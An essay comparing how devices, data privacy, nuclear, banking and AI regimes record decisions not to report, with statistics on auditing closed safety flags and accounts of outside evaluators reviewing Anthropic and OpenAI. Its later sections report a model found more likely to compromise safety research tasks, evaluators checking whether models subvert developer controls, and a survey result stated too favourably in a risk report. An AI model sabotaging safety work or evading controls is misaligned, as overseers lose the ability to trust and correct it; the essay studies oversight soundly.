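The FDA's medical device reporting (MDR) rule covers deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Section 803.18, *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records* (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a file on each event with "all documentation of your deliberations and decision making processes" about whether it "was or was not reportable". Hospitals must keep the file for two years, and manufacturers and importers for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. FDA staff may read and copy it at any reasonable time.

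Read literally, this requires keeping whatever documents the deliberations produced, but doesn't set a minimum for how much anyone must write. A manufacturer must also keep the results of its evaluation of each event on file, so it can't comply without keeping some record.

Companies also repair or withdraw devices they have already sold, and some of these actions are too minor to report. eCFR's *Records of corrections and removals not required to be reported* requires a "justification for not reporting" these actions, with conclusions and any follow-up. A designated person must review and evaluate the justification, but the rule doesn't specify how independent that person must be. The company must keep the justification for two years beyond the device's expected life, even if it stops making the device. If a new manufacturer takes over the product, it must also take over the file.

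On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced its rules on complaint files with a version built around an international quality standard. The old text, reproduced by FindLaw, required a manufacturer that did not investigate a complaint to record the reason and the name of the person responsible for that decision. The manufacturer must still document the reason, as FDA (2024) confirmed when it published the new rules, but the new US text, in eCFR's *Control of records*, does not require the name. The FDA also dropped a proposal to require a signature from everyone who approved a record, after companies called it burdensome. An inspector may therefore be able to learn why a company did not investigate a complaint but not who made that decision.

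The new text explicitly requires a company that skips an investigation because it has already looked into a similar complaint to keep a justification. The old rules covered this case only through their general duty to record a reason. Pointing to an earlier investigation is a common way to close a case in any industry, but it is risky because the new complaint may only appear similar to the old one.

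Inspectors can also now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rules kept from them. Several companies had warned that this might make the reports less complete. The FDA replied that manufacturers already show them to other regulators. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, inspectors may also read records from before the change, so some employees wrote audit reports without expecting inspectors to see them.

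### Personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that loses or exposes personal data must tell the national data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 33(5) requires the organisation to document the facts, effects and response for every breach, including those it does not report. The record must "enable the supervisory authority to verify compliance".

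The article does not list reasons among the things the record must contain, though an authority can hardly verify a decision not to notify without them. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines recommend that an organisation write down its justification for not notifying, including why it thought a risk was unlikely.

US health privacy rules also presume that the organisation must notify, and they are more detailed about how it can rebut that presumption. Any improper use or disclosure of patient records counts as a breach unless the hospital, insurer or contractor responsible demonstrates a low probability that the records were compromised. It must consider at least four things: how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who received it, whether that person actually obtained or viewed it, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk. Section 164.414 gives the organisation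 the "burden of demonstrating" that it sent every required notice or that no breach occurred. It must keep the evidence for six years.

Suppose a hospital emails a patient's test results to the wrong clinic, and the clinic's receptionist confirms in writing that she deleted the message unopened. The hospital can file her confirmation with a short risk assessment and need not notify the patient. If the hospital keeps no record and a regulator asks about the email two years later, the hospital will probably be unable to justify not notifying the patient, even if the receptionist did delete the message unopened.

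### Nuclear power

A nuclear plant's licence is based on a safety analysis, which describes the plant and how it would behave in an accident. Engineers often want to replace equipment or rewrite procedures that the analysis covers. Section 50.59 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rules lets the operator do so without prior approval if the change leaves the plant's technical specifications unaltered and meets none of eight criteria. These include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the possibility of a new type of accident, and a departure from the calculation method used in the safety analysis.

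The operator is deciding not to ask permission, rather than not to report, but it is still judging for itself that the regulator need not be involved. It must keep "a written evaluation which provides the bases for the determination". It must keep evaluations of changes to the plant itself until the licence ends, which can be decades later, and those for procedures and tests for five years.

The operator must also send the NRC a brief description of these changes, with a summary of each evaluation, at least every 24 months. This gives the NRC a list of negative determinations, and it can choose which to examine, whereas device makers and hospitals normally show their reasons only when an official asks.

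The list is incomplete because a proposed change first goes through a quick screening to see whether it needs a full evaluation. Under NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, the legal duty to keep records does not cover changes that are screened out. The guidance still advises plants to document why they screened out a change, with more detail for changes that matter more to safety. So even in nuclear power, the record-keeping rules are weakest at the initial screening, where engineers can drop a question before anyone has studied it closely.

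### Banks

US banks must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves money laundering or certain other illegal activity. They normally have 30 days to file. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, for use by police and prosecutors.

FinCEN encouraged banks to document decisions not to file suspicious activity reports but never required it. FFIEC, the council of federal bank regulators, went further in its examiners' manual, writing in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* that banks should record "the specific reason for filing or not filing". An FFIEC checklist told examiners to find out whether a bank had procedures for documenting decisions not to file. According to Money Laundering News, the practice became ingrained over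 the years.

Documenting decisions not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) also became expensive. Lawyers at WilmerHale recall in *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (JD Supra, 2025) that enforcement attorneys second-guessed decisions that banks had not exhaustively justified. Banks then spent heavily on explaining why activity was not suspicious, with little benefit to the police. Treasury Under Secretary Hurley made a similar complaint in September 2025, saying that "every hour spent documenting a non-SAR is an hour not spent protecting Americans" (*Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*).

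Three weeks later, FinCEN (2025) and four other regulators announced that there was "no requirement or expectation" that banks document a decision not to file. A bank that documents the decision anyway can usually write "a short, concise statement", and may want to write more after a complex investigation. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, calls this a reversal of longstanding guidance, although the regulators say it changes no legal requirement. As of March 2026, the examiners' manual opened with a notice deferring to the new guidance but still contained the old sentence further down.

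Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to stay below the limit. The October guidance makes clear that deposits near the limit do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report (SAR). An analyst who decides not to file one might write a short note like this invented example: "Cash deposits of $9,200, $9,600 and $8,900 match the restaurant's usual weekend takings. I found no sign that the owner is avoiding the $10,000 report." The note records what the analyst checked for and the fact that decided it, and would take a minute or two to write.

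Darley Steide, a specialist at one of the regulators, said that banks with policies calling for "excessive documentation" of decisions not to report need to update them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking regulators address ‘pain points’ in suspicious activity reporting* (2025). Some lawyers still advise banks to keep writing notes. ReVeal (2025), in *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements*, considers this prudent because a note shows an examiner that the bank carefully considered the facts. Rusch (2025), in *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports*, suggests that banks may want extra internal guidance for extraordinary cases, such as a decision not to report a high-risk customer. WilmerHale's lawyers expect many banks to keep writing notes for quality control.

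ReVeal's advice makes sense in light of the examiners' manual, under which examiners should not criticise a bank for failing to file if it has an established process and followed it, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. A bank without notes will find it harder to prove that it followed its process. But a bank with notes still has to guess how much to write. King & Spalding's *FinCEN Relaxes Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements via Four New FAQs* points out that the guidance refers to an "appropriate" level of documentation that can vary.

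In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule to focus supervision and enforcement on significant or systematic failures instead of technical compliance. Hurley had said that regulators should judge a bank mainly by how well it reports what the police need, and then by how rarely it misses what it should have caught. Examiners can find some missed cases by reviewing the transactions, but without notes they will often be unable to tell whether an analyst misjudged the evidence or never saw it.

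### The rules side by side

| Who decides | Trigger | Content of the record | Retention | Official reader | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank | Decision not to file a SAR | None required; a short statement is optional | No set period (five years for SARs that the bank files) | Bank examiners | None for a missing note, but fines for failing to file |
| US device maker: events | Possible device-related death, serious injury or malfunction | Deliberations on whether the event was reportable | Two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer | FDA | Warning letter, seizure or court action |
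| US device maker: repairs and withdrawals | Correction or removal that it need not report | Justification, conclusions, follow-up and a designated person's review | Two years beyond the device's expected life | FDA | Warning letter, seizure or court action |
| Organisation under the GDPR | Any personal data breach | Facts, effects and response; guidelines add the reasons for not notifying | No set period | Data protection authority | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
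| US holder of health data | Improper use or disclosure of patient records | Evidence that compromise is unlikely, normally a risk assessment | Six years | Department of Health and Human Services | Civil fines that rise with the degree of fault |
| US nuclear plant | Change without prior approval | Written evaluation of why the change needs no licence amendment | Until the licence ends, or five years for procedures and tests | NRC, which also receives summaries | Notice of violation, fine or order |

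### Why the banks got relief

The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, reported in 2018 that 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 SARs. Roughly 15 million alerts therefore led to no report. If analysts spent two minutes explaining each of those, the notes would take about 500,000 hours, or a year's work for some 250 people. At half an hour each, they would take a year's work for more than 3,800 people. Hurley had complained of an "increasingly onerous level of documentation", and these figures are a good reason to keep notes short, but a weaker reason to omit them.

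Banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report they file, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. There seems to be no comparable figure for documenting decisions not to file, so the regulators dropped that expectation without publishing a measure of the time it took.

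Volume can't be the whole explanation, because the FDA receives more than two million device reports a year and manufacturers still have to keep their deliberations on events they don't report. A missed case is usually worse in medicine than in banking. A faulty implant can keep injuring other patients who have the same model. A missed SAR rarely has an identifiable victim, and another bank may report the same customer. In the Bank Policy Institute's sample, a median of 4% of SARs led to any follow-up from law enforcement.

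All three industries have inspectors, so the presence of inspectors doesn't explain why banks got relief. Inspectors contributed to the problem in banking because nobody had defined what counted as a sufficient explanation. A nuclear engineer can stop writing after addressing eight criteria, but a bank analyst trying to prove that a customer is not suspicious has no defined stopping point. Banks understandably wrote too much rather than risk enforcement action.

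What an organization must record can also depend on whether reporting is the default. A hospital that mishandles patient records must notify people unless its documentation shows that it qualifies for an exception. A bank's duty to report begins only when it has reason for suspicion, so an analyst who finds none has no exception to prove. The device rules don't fit this pattern well, because manufacturers' duty to report an event also depends on what the evidence suggests, but they must still record their reasons for not reporting.

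AI companies make some decisions that resemble a bank's and others that resemble a nuclear plant's. OpenAI's rule for calling the police is like the banking rule, because a reviewer must find an imminent and credible risk before the company makes a referral. The number of flags can be similar too. Anthropic's scan of its transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. The banks' experience is a good reason not to demand a memo for every flag. A finding that a model falls below a weapons threshold is more like a change at a nuclear plant, since a company makes only a few such findings each year and a mistake could be catastrophic. A company would have time to write a full explanation for each one, so the argument for relieving banks of this work doesn't apply.

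### Have these records caught mistakes?

No regulator appears to publish a count of wrong decisions discovered because someone had recorded the reasons. Individual cases suggest the records are more useful for working out what went wrong than for preventing it.

At the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, Southern California Edison installed new steam generators after concluding under section 50.59 that the design change did not itself need a licence amendment. A tube in one of the generators leaked in January 2012, and the plant never produced power again. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that agency staff had inspected the utility's evaluation in 2009 and missed shortcomings that another NRC team found after the leak. Having the evaluation in writing made it possible to find the flaws but did not ensure that inspectors would. A full licence review might not have prevented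 the leak either, because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the steam flow that made the tubes vibrate.

Device files were similarly useful after the fact at Philips Respironics. In 2021 the company recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and enter the user's airway. FDA inspectors then had its complaint files searched for words such as "foam", "particles" and "black", which turned up more than 222,000 complaints going back to 2008. The search terms were broad, so many of these complaints must have had other causes. But before April 2021 Philips had sent the FDA only 30 reports that it linked to the foam. The files let inspectors question the company's earlier judgments, though only after the recall, when they knew what to search for.

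In December 2020 Ireland's data protection authority fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it inadequately. The case shows that regulators enforce the duty to keep records. It doesn't show that such records reveal wrong decisions not to report, because Twitter did eventually report the breach.

Explanations of closed cases don't cover the cases that never reached a reviewer. Rusch cites a $1.3 billion penalty that FinCEN imposed on TD Bank in 2024, partly for failing to file SARs on thousands of transactions. According to the US Justice Department, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored between 2018 and 2024. For most of that money, the bank's software never raised an alert, so analysts had no decision to explain.

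## What can an auditor learn from the cases that were closed?

An auditor can count the false alarms among the cases a company escalated by reading only those cases, but has to read the closed cases to find out how many real dangers the company missed.

Suppose a company flags 10,000 conversations in a year, and reviewers escalate 200 and close the other 9,800. The auditor checks the 200 and finds that 150 deserved to be escalated. That figure doesn't show that the company is careful, because the auditor would get it whether the closed files held no missed cases or a thousand.

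The auditor then re-examines 300 closed files picked at random and decides that reviewers should have escalated three of them. That is 1%, so the best estimate is about 98 missed cases among the 9,800 closed files. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 20 to 280 missed cases. At the low end, the company caught 150 of the 170 cases that needed escalation (88%). At the high end, it caught 150 of 430 (35%). If the auditor read 3,000 files and again found that 1% should have been escalated, the range would narrow to roughly 70 to 130 missed cases.

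Even if the auditor finds no errors in the 300 files, dozens of missed cases could remain among the closed files. This is a serious limitation because a single missed case can be a mass shooting. If 1% of the closed files were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding none therefore lets the auditor say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 98 cases were missed. To be equally confident that fewer than ten were missed, the auditor would have to read about 2,500 files without finding an error.

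The sample also has to be random and come from a complete list of closed cases. If the company chooses the 300 files, or omits from the list the cases that software closed before a person saw them, the auditor can't use the calculation to draw conclusions about the rest.

### What the reasons add to the count

The auditor could do all this without the reviewers' reasons, by reading the conversations and applying the rule again, but written reasons help catch the auditor's own mistakes. An auditor who wrongly rejects 1% of sound decisions will report about three errors in 300 files even if the company has missed nothing. If the reviewer wrote "the threat is a passage from a published novel, which I found", the auditor can check that and withdraw the objection. If the reviewer wrote nothing, the auditor knows only that the two of them disagree.

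Recorded reasons also help the auditor decide where to look next. Suppose reviewers closed 600 of the 9,800 files because they took the conversation for fiction. A random sample of 300 would include about 18 of those. If all three errors in the sample are among the 18, that is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it suggests that reviewers wrongly closed around one in six of the "fiction" files. The auditor can then read all 600 and probably find most of the missed cases. Without recorded reasons, the auditor would have to read the 9,500 closed files outside the sample to do the same.

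The remedy for a wrongly closed case also depends on why the reviewer closed it, which a count of errors doesn't show. A reviewer who misread the rule needs training, and one who never saw the user's earlier messages needs better software. If the reviewer applied the rule correctly and the result was still bad, the company needs a different rule.

### Like cases and moving standards

An auditor can also use the reasons to check whether a company treats similar cases alike. Suppose two reviewers each get 1,000 flags at random, and one escalates 40 while the other escalates 10. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, but the numbers don't show which reviewer is right or what they disagree about. Their notes might show that one closes every case that doesn't include a date for the attack, while the other doesn't think a date matters. At OpenAI, such notes could have shown whether everyone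 was applying the same version of the test for calling the police.

A standard can also change over time without anybody deciding to change it. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and the design did not permit any gas damage to them. Engineers first found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They found it on many later flights, but each time NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, judged the risk acceptable and the flights continued.

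The Rogers Commission investigated the accident for President Reagan and reported in 1986. It found that NASA's booster manager had formally restricted further launches after a particularly bad case, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row before Challenger. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the restriction or the waivers. In the commission's view, NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk because they "got away with it last time".

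The commission also found that the discussion on the night before the launch had focused on earlier flights with damaged seals, a mistake much like that of an auditor who reads only the escalated cases. Engineers worried that cold would stiffen the seals, but damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather, so those flights alone showed no clear link with temperature. The link appeared only when the commission added the flights without damage. Seals had suffered heat damage on only three of the 20 flights with seal temperatures of 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below, and the air temperature was 36°F when Challenger launched.

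In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA managers mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to the schedule. Before each flight they reviewed the damage, wrote down why it was acceptable and used that decision as the starting point for the next one. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". If Vaughan is right, an auditor who checked only whether NASA had followed its procedures could have passed every flight. To see the problem, the auditor would have had to read the decisions in order and compare the latest one with the original design instead of with the previous flight.

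Vaughan could reconstruct this history because NASA had kept so many records, but those records had not prevented the accident. An auditor at an AI company would therefore need to apply old standards to new cases. For example, Anthropic had a reason for lowering its warning level for the virus-planning trial from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, and disclosed it. An auditor could keep scoring each new model against both numbers, and would then notice if the company lowered the level again just as a model was about to reach it.

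### What outsiders have found in Anthropic's reasons

METR has already re-examined Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, and pointed out a mistake in how the company had reported the evidence. The finding depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, five of whom had first given answers suggesting that the model could. According to the *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement with the survey questions, details of its follow-up with respondents, some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress, and an internal review of the risk report.

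Anthropic had reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, it disclosed that one of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR wrote that, accurately stated, fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not answered. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

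The questionnaire included a statement to staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and it put the crucial question in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording could have nudged people towards reassuring answers. It recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option such as "very unlikely", meaning less than a 1% chance.

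METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, and no survey could have filled it. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. But progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

In a summary published in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It was persuaded largely by its own tests and by the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had reached the right answer would have found no problem, yet the report's reasoning could fail on a stronger model.

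METR could not settle whether Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees. It had no reason to think this had happened, but it had received only summaries of the follow-ups, and the original messages would have been much better evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though it neither used that right nor redacted anything.

Later reviews had different kinds of access. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, which is enough to judge an argument but not to check the cases behind it. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR received extensive internal data as well as the report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible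 that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's private reasoning was closer to METR's view than its public reasoning was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was not false, but it made a close call look like a clear negative. Outsiders learned this only because METR had read both versions.

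Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

Readers who have only a system card are worse off. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a Norwegian research centre's comparison of that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not test the models. They found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest results, because these depend on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers. They also thought that the card presented the model as safer than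 the evidence showed. For example, Anthropic reported beneath a reassuring headline that British government testers had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic still disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into training data.

### Evaluators inside the labs

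In autumn 2026 both companies began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that the six METR staff have company hardware and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work. Whether METR can open a particular closed case will depend on the risk team's own access to it and on whether anyone wrote it up.

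At OpenAI the terms are narrower and vary by evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes those for METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a third group, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI. These are the parts that matter for closed cases:

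| Evaluator at OpenAI | Relevant access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Samples of transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run. |
| Apollo Research | Monitoring systems, behaviour they flagged and records of changes to training | The pilot lasts four months. OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. |
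| Transluce | Many transcripts from past training and test runs, and safety case documents | The pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. |

METR's assignment is most like the audit of 300 files, because it includes looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo will assess the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. To test this claim properly, Apollo will need to know which flags staff dismissed and why.

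Apollo's terms also give OpenAI's staff a reason to record why they closed a case. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If the reasons exist only in someone's memory, Apollo may learn them but be unable to report them. A note written on the day of the decision might be the independent evidence Apollo needs, although OpenAI could still ask to redact it.

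These arrangements may be weaker than they look. Safety researchers told NPR that the OpenAI programme falls far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. But Apollo secured the right to explain publicly how the limits affected its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused.

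OpenAI's first assessments concern models during training and internal use, so they don't cover decisions about whether to report a user to the police. Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, may not cover those decisions either, because the law is about catastrophic risk. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have a mandate to randomly sample the user cases that OpenAI's reviewers closed.

### When the file is only paperwork

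A large, tidy set of records can do harm. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, the written argument that it was safe to fly, for a Ministry of Defence project team. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

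Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the Nimrod's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as filling in forms. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

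Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander called this kind of failure "probative blindness" in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017). Safety work is probatively blind when it makes people more confident without giving them real information about whether the system is safe. An analysis that was always going to conclude "acceptable" is probatively blind, however long it is.

The same thing could easily happen with closed concerns at an AI company. Reviewers who have to explain every decision will learn which phrases satisfy their managers. Auditors short of time will check that each file has a note instead of reading the conversation. A language model can write a plausible reason for each of 9,800 closed flags in an afternoon, leaving the company with a complete set of reasons that nobody thought about. The company will look safer than one with 9,800 blank files, even if both have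 missed the same 98 cases. Worse, a manager uneasy about the number of closed cases can look at the notes and stop worrying. On this view, a blank file is better because it doesn't mislead anyone.

This is a very good argument against judging a company by the notes alone, but a weaker one against keeping them, because an auditor who goes back to the original conversations will find the same three errors in 300 whatever is in the notes. Similarly, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none.

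A useful note contains a claim that could turn out to be false. "No credible risk identified" fits almost any case, while "The user is 15, and the school named in the messages closed in 2019" contains two claims that an auditor can check. An auditor can test a batch of notes by removing the case numbers, shuffling the notes and asking somebody to match each one to its conversation. If that person can't, the notes contain almost no information about the cases.

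Having to write a reason should also change some decisions. A reviewer who tries to explain why a threat isn't credible should sometimes find the explanation unconvincing and escalate the case. A company could count how often this happens. If it never happens in thousands of cases, the reviewers are probably deciding first and justifying the decision afterwards.

A company can test both its reviewers and their notes by slipping cases it knows are serious into the queue. Suppose it plants 50 and the reviewers escalate 45. The reviewers miss about one in ten cases of that kind, and the company now has five notes that give reasons for a wrong decision. It can mix those five with notes from sound decisions and give them all to an auditor who doesn't know which is which. If the auditor finds the five as convincing as the rest, a convincing note at that company is not evidence that the reviewer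 was right.

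## Does the fear of lawsuits make people write less?

Fear of lawsuits has changed what people write at several large companies, but nobody seems to have measured how much it affects safety records. The fear is reasonable, because a note can easily end up in a US court.

### How a note reaches court

In discovery, plaintiffs in a US federal court can demand any document that is relevant to a claim or defence, as long as it isn't privileged and the effort of producing it is proportionate to the case. They can ask for everything the company wrote about an account without knowing that a particular note exists, and the company has to search for it. A judge can limit who sees the documents, but the plaintiffs can still use them to build their case.

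A company must stop deleting relevant material as soon as it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if nobody has filed one. This duty can cover a lot of material. In May 2025 a judge in the copyright litigation brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete.

If a company loses electronic messages it should have kept, a federal judge can order it to repair the damage to the other side's case. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the messages, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. These penalties don't apply to a company that never wrote a note, so the rules discourage destroying records much more than they discourage failing to write them.

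Plaintiffs suing for negligence usually have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a reviewer's worried note helps them do that. A note can also expose the company to punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. In California, plaintiffs can win them by proving that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. If an ordinary employee was responsible, the plaintiffs must also show that an officer, director or senior manager knew about the conduct in advance, authorised it or later approved it. This gives a company a perverse reason to keep alarming notes away from its executives, since escalating a concern and then doing nothing can increase what the company owes.

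Government agencies can demand documents before any victim sues. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Staff who close a safety concern at these companies now have good reason to expect an outsider to read their explanation.

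### Why privilege rarely covers a routine review

Two protections let a company withhold documents. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an engineer who tells a lawyer about a fault may still have to testify about it. Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. The other side can sometimes obtain the factual parts of these documents if it badly needs them and can't get the information elsewhere.

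A reviewer who closes a flagged conversation is usually doing neither of these things. The company would need someone to review the flag even if nobody sued, and the bank Capital One lost to a similar argument in 2020.

A hacker stole data on about 100 million of Capital One's US customers and applicants. The bank's outside lawyers arranged for Mandiant, a security company, to investigate, and the bank later argued that Mandiant's report was work product. A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order. Capital One had already been paying Mandiant to stand by for such incidents, and the lawyers' agreement with Mandiant called for essentially the same services. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The court concluded that Capital One would have commissioned a very similar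 report even without any prospect of a lawsuit.

A company can avoid this problem by running two investigations. After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target had one team look into the causes for business purposes and another inform its lawyers, and a judge let it withhold most of the second team's work as privileged. An AI company could do the same after a serious incident, but doing so for thousands of closed flags would be impractical. It also couldn't freely show the second team's work to an evaluator such as METR, because sharing a privileged document with outsiders often ends the privilege.

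A company that defends itself in court by saying it took legal advice and acted in good faith generally has to disclose that advice. If the best evidence of a careful decision is in a privileged memo, the company may have to choose between using the memo and keeping it secret.

### General Motors and the missing notes

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.2 million cars in the United States because their ignition switches could slip out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and could stop the airbags from inflating. GM had known about the stalling for years. In 2004 a Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on GM's test track when the driver's knee brushed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

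GM hired Anton Valukas, the chairman of one of its outside law firms, to find out why it had taken so long to act on a defective switch. Valukas reported that some employees "did not take notes at all at critical safety meetings" because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to, as quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Investigators found no order banning notes, so the belief alone was apparently enough to stop employees from taking them. The switch had passed through an "astonishing number of committees", and Valukas could not work out who had made the decisions.

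GM had also trained staff in how to write. The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, published slides from a session in January 2008 with its settlement, NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014). They listed words to avoid in reports and presentations. Some, such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque", were no great loss to engineering, but the list also included "dangerous", "serious" and "safety related". Associated Press' *GM recall investigation reveals banned words* counted 68 entries and reported GM's warning that "defect" could be read as a legal admission. The slides suggested replacements:

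| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Good, bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |
| Failed | An exact description, such as "visible crack 25mm long" |

Some of this advice is good. A crack's measurements are more useful than the word "failed", and the slides also told engineers to make sure somebody dealt with each risk they identified. GM had studied ten weeks of safety comments from people driving company cars and judged that 34% contained inappropriate language. The slides gave a model comment about windscreen wipers that ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes, which was enough detail for an engineer to start work at once.

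But one of the unhelpful examples was "Dangerous... almost caused accident", which a safety team needs to know when deciding which report to open first. GM could have asked the driver to add what had happened, but instead it discouraged the word "dangerous", which would have made a reader hurry. The slides also showed memos that had embarrassed other carmakers in court, so GM was evidently thinking about lawsuits as well as clear prose.

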